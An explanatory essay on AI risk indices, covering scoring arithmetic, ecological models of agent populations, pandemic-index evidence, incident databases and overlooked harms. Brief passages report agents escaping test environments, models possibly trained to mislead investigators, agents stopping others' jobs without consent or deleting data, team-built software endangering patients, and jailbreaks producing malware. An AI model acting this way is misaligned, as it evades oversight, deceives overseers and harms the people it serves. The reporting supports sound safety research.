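Many risk scores begin with someone's opinion, such as a rating of 4 out of 5 for likelihood. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes basing such ratings on facts that other people can check. Its framework contains 64 factors in seven categories, including data, models and third parties, and is mainly for organisations outside the technology industry. To assess how likely a system is to discriminate, an assessor asks whether anyone has tested it for bias, how diverse the affected people are, and whether it has caused discrimination before.

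Some factors affect the likelihood of harm and others affect its impact. Murphy and Matthews try not to count any factor under both. For example, they divide a system's complexity into the complexity of the model, which makes failure more likely, and the system's autonomy, which makes failure more damaging.

Each rating starts at 1, and each relevant factor may add one level, up to a maximum of 5. In their example, an organisation is worried about exposing sensitive data. It has many users, and the data are both very sensitive and very valuable. These three factors raise the impact rating to at least 4. The assessor then calculates:

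Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Control effectiveness, which describes how well safeguards work, also runs from 1 to 5.

The arithmetic could mislead a user. Four relevant factors are enough to reach the top rating, so a system with four gets the same score as one with nine. Every factor also counts equally, although a very large number of users might matter more than the commercial value of the data.

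The treatment of safeguards is a more serious problem. A system with the highest likelihood and impact scores 10 if its controls are rated 3, 5 if they are rated 4, and 0 if they are rated 5. An optimistic manager can therefore cut the most dangerous system's score from 5 to 0 by raising its control rating one level. The lowest control rating still lowers the score by 20%, even if the safeguards do nothing.

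Murphy and Matthews argue that small overlaps between likelihood and impact factors have little effect because the scoring is additive. But the assessor adds factors only within each rating and then multiplies the two ratings. If both ratings are 3, a new one-point factor that belongs under one of them raises their product from 9 to 12. Counting it under both raises the product to 16.

The paper describes the conversion from factors to ratings as a flexible guideline, ideally combined with expert judgement. It acknowledges that the framework still needs testing in real organisations, including whether it reduces incidents, and that some combinations of factors may require a different calculation. There is no evidence yet that the framework improves assessments. Its best feature is that two assessors who disagree can identify the factor they disagree about, which is difficult when each has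 only written down a number.

An inexpensive first test would be to have two teams independently rate the same 20 systems. If their ratings often differ by two levels, small differences between systems mean little. Organisations could also replace the control rating with a measured effect where possible. For example, if a bank finds in a trial that call-backs stop half of attempted frauds, it can multiply the risk by 0.5.

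The weights need similar scrutiny because they can change the ranking. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean ranks Ecosystem A as riskier than B. If the weight on adoption rises from 33% to more than 37.5%, B ranks as riskier, however the rest is split between the other two factors. Few experts could defend one of those weights over the other. An analyst can instead try every possible set of weights, and A is riskier in about 61% of them. That percentage describes the comparison more accurately than either ranking, because it shows how much the result depends on weights that the data can't determine.

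### Interaction and feedback

Indices usually assume that a small change in a factor has a small effect on risk. Ecologists have long studied systems where this isn't true, such as a fish population that recovers from light fishing but collapses when fishing increases slightly. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of thinking to AI and derives three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems. The paper presents the indicators as illustrations of a method, so it is better support for trying ecological models than for relying on any particular reading from them.

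*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) gives a separate example, a simple model of AI agents that gain resources through successful attempts, such as cyberattacks. Successful attempts add agents to the population, and the environment's defences remove them. If the agents work alone, the population grows only when each agent's ability exceeds some level. If they collaborate, larger groups are more capable, so the population grows when it is above a critical size.

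A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that defenders remove 10% of the agents each day. Each agent adds an average of 0.02 new agents a day, plus another 0.001 for every agent in the population:

Daily growth rate = 0.02 + 0.001 × number of agents − 0.10

The critical size is 80 agents. A population of 60 shrinks by 2% a day at first, while a population of 100 grows by 2% a day and then ever faster, even though its agents are no more skilled. An index that added a point for every 20 agents would add two points for a rise from 20 to 60 and two for a rise from 60 to 100, although only the second rise turns decline into growth.

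*Ecology of AI Agents* recommends "population pacing", which means deploying gradually larger groups and testing how their ability grows, so that developers can estimate the critical size before they reach it. This seems sensible, but the theory comes from a toy model, and the critical size would also depend on defences that change over time. A group slightly smaller than the limit found in one test could therefore still be unsafe elsewhere.

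Feedback can also run through the wider economy. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* points to models that train on other models' text, and to links between AI systems and critical infrastructure. It recommends intervening early and setting thresholds that prompt a timely response. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* offers governments and banks a broader method for studying tipping points and connected risks, with AI as one possible application. Such methods can reveal connections that an index leaves out, but they require many more assumptions, so their extra realism doesn't guarantee a more accurate number.

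Attackers create another kind of feedback when they respond to the assessment itself. Brown and Cox point out that a forecast of where terrorists will strike can become wrong if the terrorists learn of it and attack elsewhere. Similarly, a public index that ranked banks by their vulnerability to voice fraud would give fraudsters a list of targets. The ranking could be accurate when published but wrong a month later. A government might therefore send detailed scores to the banks privately and publish only the national total.

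### Testing an index when disasters are rare

The best way to test an index is to compare its readings with later harm, but for catastrophes there is very little to compare. Suppose an index puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one. Ten such years would therefore favor the lower estimate by only 1.5 to one, which is weak evidence. It would take about 56 years without a catastrophe to reach ten to one, and AI would be very different by then.

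*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats this as one of the field's unsolved problems. Its 29 authors include Slattery, Wisakanto and Murray, who led work on the AI Risk Repository, probabilistic risk assessment for AI and scenario models, so the criticism comes partly from people who build such tools. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or absent for unlikely but severe harms. Assessors may then have to rely on expert opinion, but researchers have done little work on when it is appropriate for frontier AI and where it fails.

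Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk or allocate money. For example, someone who sees one model scored 6.2 and another 5.9 may not realise that experts' estimates for each ranged from 3 to 9. They add that one harm may come about through several interacting scenarios, which a single number can't describe.

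There is also no agreed way to combine harms as different as financial losses, deaths and rights violations into one judgement about a model. Older safety standards sometimes accept an increase in one risk if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere, but it is unclear whether a developer should be able to offset a higher risk of biological attack with a lower risk of discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Such a rule would at least prevent a low average risk from hiding a disastrous one.

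Assessors can test some parts of an index without waiting for a catastrophe. Fraud is common enough that they can compare forecasts with losses every year. For a biological attack, researchers can run uplift studies and test whether suppliers notice suspicious orders. These tests can reveal errors in part of an estimate but can't confirm the whole, because real attackers may not behave like volunteers in a study.

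A safety margin can allow for some of the remaining error. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin that covers limits in the assessment, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. If a developer would stop at a score of 60 and its test scores could be ten points too low, it should stop at 50. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out.

### How a pandemic index fared

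Epidemic experts have been able to test their assessments against a real event, which AI assessors have not. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, was first published in October 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that neither this index nor another preparedness score correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died.

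Later results were more favourable. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared pre-pandemic scores with death rates in Britain and the major countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. How well the index appeared to perform therefore depended on when the death rates were measured.

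Part of the explanation may be that well-prepared countries counted their dead more completely. Ledesma and colleagues therefore used excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, for 183 countries over 2020 and 2021. Because COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones, they also adjusted for age, dividing each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people in each age group had died at the American rate. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. Higher scores still went with fewer deaths when the researchers accounted for national income.

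This supports the index, but a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The finding also disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths. Whether the evidence supports the index therefore depends partly on which estimate of the death toll is right.

The best predictor among the index's six categories was the "risk environment", which covers broad conditions such as political stability, infrastructure and public confidence in government. Its correlation was −0.59. The correlation for the outbreak detection category was only −0.26, even though detection sounds much more relevant. An AI index might likewise predict better by measuring how well a government works in general than by counting its AI policies, though nobody has tested this.

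Similar indices have had mixed results elsewhere. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) examined two indices that score American states. Higher scores on both were associated with higher reported death rates in the first period of the pandemic. In the second period, higher scores on one were associated with lower excess mortality, and there were no other significant relationships. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that the Global Health Security Index predicts outcomes for countries that are not islands, but that islands had a very different pandemic. It recommends more emphasis on border controls in preparedness measures. An AI index may similarly need separate tests for countries that develop leading models and countries that only import them.

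Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend such indices on other grounds. They argue that total deaths are too simple a measure of success, and that the indices don't fully capture political leadership and trust, without which a country may not use the capacity it has. More fundamentally, they say the indices are meant to find gaps that countries can fill. A shortage of laboratories, for example, is worth fixing even if the number of laboratories doesn't predict deaths.

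Their defence works well for a list of gaps but less well for an overall score, because readers naturally take a higher score to mean a safer country. If the score isn't meant to predict outcomes, its publishers could report only the gaps.

AI assessors can expect the same trouble with counting. Better reporting raises the number of recorded incidents, so a sound index of preparedness might appear to fail in its first year. Researchers could reduce disputes over the results by deciding in advance which harms they will count, over what period and with what adjustments. Otherwise an index's supporters and critics can each keep changing the test until they get the result they want.

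### What an imprecise reading can still detect

An estimate that is too low by the same proportion every year still gives the correct percentage change. In the hospital example, multiplying the averages gave 1.5 harms per 1,000 cases instead of 2.1. If every hospital increases its use of AI by a quarter, the heavy users reach 100% and the light users 25%. The estimate rises to 1.9 and the true figure to 2.6. Both have risen by 25%, so a minister could still use the estimate to see how fast harm was growing.

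Comparisons over time also require a consistent method. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Index for Risk Management*, a 2016 guide to INFORM, any change in the method also applies to at least the previous five years of data. The guide introduced five risk classes with fixed thresholds, which are more useful than ranks for following one country over time.

Small changes in a combined score deserve little attention. INFORM's developers round many scores to one decimal place because more digits would suggest more accuracy than the data have. As a result, many of the 191 countries tie, and there are only 61 different ranks. If two teams scoring the same AI ecosystem typically differ by half a point, a rise of 0.2 in a year could easily come from a change in who did the scoring. A rise of two points over three years, with most of the separate indicators moving the same way, would be much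 harder to dismiss.

The main danger is that the overlap between factors changes. Suppose the hospitals with a high harm rate start using AI for every case, and the safer ones stop using it. Average adoption remains 50%, so the estimate from national averages stays at 1.5, but true harm climbs from 2.1 to 2.5. A government could catch this by examining a few dozen randomly chosen hospitals in detail each year and checking whether the heaviest users of AI are still the ones with the highest harm rates.

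## Which harms the factors miss

Risk factors can miss a harm that grows while the measurements of capability, adoption, release and resilience all stay the same. Even a detailed yearly sample of hospitals can miss a harm if nobody asks about it. For example, investigators might record every error an AI system makes without asking whether patients can get a person to reconsider a refusal. Studying what AI has already done to people is one way to find such harms.

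### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), written for CSET, uses the AI Incident Database. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), an AI system must have been a necessary cause of each alleged harm or near harm in the database. It counts 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 snapshot, dating back to 2003. Some incidents group several related cases, so the number of separate harms is higher.

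Hoffmann began with more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined in depth, and looked for patterns in how each led to harm. These incidents weren't a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023. Hoffmann therefore checked the patterns against a random 200 incidents. The result was six mechanisms. Harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems are intentional, while AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm are not. Setting the mechanisms beside the usual risk factors shows where the gaps are:

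| Mechanism | Example from Hoffmann | Closest risk factor | What that factor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images of real women | Number and motive of actors | Users who appear in no threat report |
| Misuse | Trolls report minority creators' videos so that TikTok's software removes them | Release and actors | Misuse of older, specialised systems |
| Attack on an AI system | Hackers get past a chatbot's safeguards to write malware | Strength of safeguards | Relatively little |
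| AI failure | Software in Arkansas cuts disabled people's hours of home care | Adoption and criticality | Errors in software that nobody tests |
| Failure of human oversight | Staff confirm false accusations of cheating | Autonomy | Approval that is only a formality |
| Integration harm | Scheduling software gives Starbucks staff unpredictable hours | None | Most of the harm |

The cheating case shows how an autonomy indicator can mislead. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. The software flagged 97% of recordings, which should have shown anyone that it was faulty. The company required two employees to agree before it invalidated a result, yet it invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. An assessor who asked only whether people approved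 each decision would have recorded two human checks per case.

Integration harm occurs when software works as intended but does damage because of where an organisation uses it. For example, Chicago's police adopted a system that detects gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. Testing how well the system recognises gunshots would not reveal this harm.

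### Does harm follow capability?

AI failure was the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 random incidents. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what models can do, because so many incidents involve single-purpose systems. The Arkansas software, for instance, only converted answers to a health questionnaire into hours of care, and it got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

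A few well-documented incidents are enough to prove that simple systems can do serious harm, but incident reports are much weaker evidence that capable systems are no more dangerous than simple ones. Hoffmann argues from examples, and calculating a correlation would require knowing how many systems of each kind are in use. Suppose 10,000 simple systems cause 100 incidents and 100 very capable systems cause 10. The simple systems account for 91% of the incidents, but each capable system is ten times as likely to cause one.

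Reporting bias makes the comparison even harder. Hoffmann notes that the database depends on journalists and so contains too many attention-grabbing cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a series of filters that an incident must pass to be recorded, such as someone recognising that AI was at fault and someone reporting it. The bias compounds with each filter. If there are four filters, and a shocking chatbot reply has an 80% chance of passing each one while a faulty credit score has a 20% chance, their chances of being recorded are 41% and 0.16%.

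If journalists prefer stories about chatbots, simple systems may cause an even larger share of harm than appears in the database. But no incident record covers catastrophes that haven't happened, which are a major reason for tracking capability.

Hoffmann's finding also needs qualifying for the agents of 2026. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 agent incidents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77, about seven times as many per month. In real use, most of the harm came from the agents' own decisions, and 32 of the 72 harmful incidents involved lost data.

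Companies let agents make such decisions partly because they are now capable enough to work with little supervision, so capability matters more than it did. But the damage still depends on what an agent can access, as with Binance's hijacked tool. Some attacks also don't need a frontier model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. Publicly available models running on local computers could power the worm.

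Like any raw count of incidents, these figures partly reflect growing use. The share of recorded incidents that cause harm is no better as a measure of risk. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found actual harm in 81 of 336 cases in which an agent acted (24%), but they warn that this figure reflects which kinds of report they collected. Hoffmann's finding is still a good argument against relying on capability alone, but the evidence no longer justifies treating capability as a minor factor.

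### Harm that outsiders cannot see

Most adoption data begin when customers get a product, but developers use their models earlier, when an adoption survey would still count them as zero. Matias and Zhang recount that in 2026 agents left their test environments during developers' security evaluations, and that some companies had not previously discovered or disclosed such incidents.

Developers' private records may be far larger than the public ones. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites a September 2026 Axios report that developers were examining tens of thousands of agent incidents. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't investigate causes or hold developers accountable when such records stay inside a company. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that confidentiality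 rules may also prevent programmers at companies that use agents from sharing transcripts.

New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2026, requires reporting by developers of frontier models, which it defines by the money and computing power used in training. Matias and Zhang argue for reporting across the whole supply chain because developers can't monitor models after people download them. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that nobody can reliably prevent this.

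Covert uses of AI may leave no record. A government that uses AI to follow dissidents has no reason to announce it, and the people it follows may never find out. Authorities also suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page features the case of a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, which became public through a prosecution.

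Counts of banned accounts are an imperfect substitute for reports from victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A rise in bans may therefore mean only that a company has hired more investigators. When the evidence is this poor, an assessor should record covert use as unknown, because a low number would suggest that it is rare.

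### People and places with little data

Incident counts also depend on where researchers look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Of the 25 about political influence, 14 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports about its election and then searched local news for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. A similar search in another small country might find as many.

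The OECD's incident monitor is much larger, with about 18,900 incidents and hazards, but it too relies on news articles. Its total can rise only because newspapers write more about AI. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. We can learn little from either trend about countries where few journalists cover AI.

Harm to a small group can be hard to see in a national figure, even when the data are good. Suppose software decides benefit claims for a million people and wrongly refuses 1% of them. An update then raises the error rate to 50% for the 10,000 claimants who have a rare disability. The overall rate rises only from 1% to about 1.5%, although 5,000 people in that group are now wrongly refused instead of 100. Error rates for each group would reveal the problem, but only for groups that someone thought to record.

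Children are a large group, but incident records contain few accounts from them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 child-related incidents from three public collections. All the accounts came from third parties, such as journalists or regulators, rather than from children.

According to the same study, incident records undercount harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a single event to report. Hoffmann leaves similar harms out of the CSET study, including the effects of overreliance on AI in education. Hours of use could be a warning sign, but assessors would need to follow people for years to learn whether the use was hurting them.

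### When agents work together

Testing one agent at a time can miss harm that arises only in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, usually a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

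The researchers asked the agents for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which they had made impossible. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and staying within the cost limit.

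Neither a model's capability nor its good behaviour when working alone reliably predicted how a team would behave. Claude Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models in the study, but software built by its teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than software it built alone. For the two less capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gaps were about one and five points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

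In the sepsis task, the main cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished software, discover that it endangered patients, and fix it. Across all five models, a single agent's software caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to four points. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

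Letting the agents chat as a group or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to change any part of the software to meet them. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they chose the two software tasks because earlier work had found a gap there. The results show that a team can be less safe than its members, but not how often this happens.

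Those agents at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that act for different people and compete for something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. They compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could send messages. The results for two Claude models in three of the settings were:

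| Setting | Measure of success | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a release deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

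In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as a team did.

In the computing task, as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. When agents arranged meals and trips, requests nearly always went to the agent that placed the final order, but in at least a third of cases that agent ordered before the request arrived.

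At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than a single agent's, so separate agents don't necessarily do worse. But agents that meet by chance on a booking website may have no common instructions and no leader.

Groups of AI agents can produce different results even when the individual agents behave the same on average. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that choose between two services, A with room for six jobs and B with room for two. If each agent independently chooses A 75% of the time, the group completes about 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine base the choice on the same random number, they all pick the same service, and the average falls to 5 (75% × 6 + 25% × 2). In the experiments, giving the agents different numbers reduced the loss. Tests of individual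 agents couldn't have detected the problem, because each service's share of the requests was nearly the same either way.

### The sociotechnical criticism

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that gaps like these arise when assessors begin with a model's capabilities and ask what harm might follow, as many do. It recommends a sociotechnical approach, which begins with a harm and works back through the people, organisations and machines that together produce it.

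The essay compares model-centred assessment to the response to Hurricane Katrina. After the levees broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But neglected public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and stronger levees don't fix those problems. Similarly, a developer can remove a fault from its model without making the public much safer.

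Professional rules are one condition that model tests don't cover. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, software that gives American patients a score for their risk of opioid misuse. Many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow the score even when they doubt it, and some patients in severe pain can't get medicine. A more accurate score would help, but it wouldn't remove the pressure on doctors.

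The essay also argues against leaving risk assessment mainly to developers and deployers. These companies have technical expertise and access to their own systems, but they are not independent and don't represent the people their products affect. The essay recommends that policymakers bring in outside groups that have what the companies lack, and pay for their work.

The criticism is most convincing for harms that people already experience, because investigators can talk to victims and trace what happened. It is less useful for an AI-assisted biological attack that nobody has yet attempted, where assessors have to rely more on capability tests. The Knight essay accepts that such tests are necessary but considers them insufficient.

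Supporters of risk factors can reply that an index could include the missing conditions, such as whether people can appeal an automated decision or whether an agent team has a safety lead. Matias and Zhang propose a modest version of this, using autonomy, deployment context and tool use alongside training compute as criteria for regulation.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, doubts that adding factors is enough. He argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that assessors should integrate social conditions with technical ones instead of adding the social ones afterwards. For example, a benefits office might score well for human review, staff training and an appeals process, but all three could be useless if its managers punish employees who overrule the software.

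Adding factors also requires more data and makes the assessment less clear. Someone has to collect comparable information from thousands of organisations, and much of it will depend on judgement, which can differ even between experts. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents, and their agreement scored only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Ten incidents is a small sample, but experts may well agree even less about something as vague as an organisation's culture.

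A long list of factors also makes an index less sensitive to each one. If the factors are equally weighted, a ten-point rise in one raises the average by two points when there are five factors, but by only 0.4 when there are 25. A sensible compromise is to add a condition when it affects several harms and different people can measure it consistently. The right of appeal probably qualifies, because it is relevant to benefits, visas and policing, and an assessor can check whether a procedure exists and how often it changes a decision.

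### How assessors can check for gaps

Assessors can look for harms the factors miss by going through a list of harms, comparing their measurements with incidents, writing scenarios and asking the people affected. Non-consensual sexual imagery, here meaning fake sexual images of real people made with AI, illustrates what each method contributes.

The simplest check is to take each harm on a list, such as the MIT repository's, and ask which measurements would change if that harm doubled. For this kind of abuse, the answers are discouraging:

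| Risk factor | Would the measurement change if the abuse doubled? |
|---|---|
| Capability of the best models | No, because the abuse doesn't need a frontier model |
| Training compute | No, for the same reason |
| Adoption | Barely, because surveys of firms and workers don't ask about it |
| Release | Only if new image models caused the rise, and not if old ones became easier to use |
| Actors | Probably not, because many offenders are classmates or acquaintances |
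| Resilience | Only if assessors measure how quickly websites remove images |

Capability mattered at first, because nobody could make these images until image generators were good enough. Hoffmann dates such generators to about 2017 and reports that incidents surged after "nudify" apps and pornographic video generators became more widely available. Advances in frontier AI now matter much less than how easily people can find and use these apps.

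Comparing the factors with incidents can reveal the same gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that companies had disclosed to investors and marked each incident as covered or missed. An assessor could do the same with risk factors. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's list, 12 involve synthetic sexual abuse, including cases at schools in Texas, Tasmania and Illinois. If no factor would have given warning of them, the assessor would mark all 12 as missed.

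Matching by general type can make coverage look better than it is. The study of company disclosures counted an incident as covered if a company had mentioned that kind of risk, and a stricter comparison of the texts would have counted fewer. Similarly, an assessor could mark all 12 cases as covered under "misuse" even though the misuse indicator tracked only hackers. Many harms also never reach a database, so finding no missed incidents doesn't prove that there are no gaps.

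Scenarios can cover harms that nobody has reported, and they help identify what to measure. Suppose a student finds a nudify app through a search engine, pays by card and posts the resulting image, which classmates share. Analysts can draw indicators from each step, such as how many of these apps appear in search results, how many payment companies serve them, and how long a platform takes to remove an image. The Knight essay describes countermeasures at several of these steps. Payment companies have promised to restrict the services they provide to businesses that produce such images, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 American law, requires platforms to remove the images when a victim asks.

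People who write scenarios may not know how a harm feels or spreads in practice, but the people affected often do. In Arkansas, people complained repeatedly about their reduced care, but neither the agency nor the software company found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look. A simple count of complaints might have exposed it much sooner.

For sexual images, victims also know whether they consented, which no detector can establish. The Knight essay therefore argues that victims should set the standard for removal, and that organisations they trust, such as StopNCII, should help companies identify the images. Assessors could work with these organisations on confidential surveys. If 1% of 100,000 pupils in a region reported that someone had made such an image of them, that would be 1,000 victims, while the local news might have covered two or three. Repeating the survey every year would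 show whether the abuse was spreading, even in years with no new image models.
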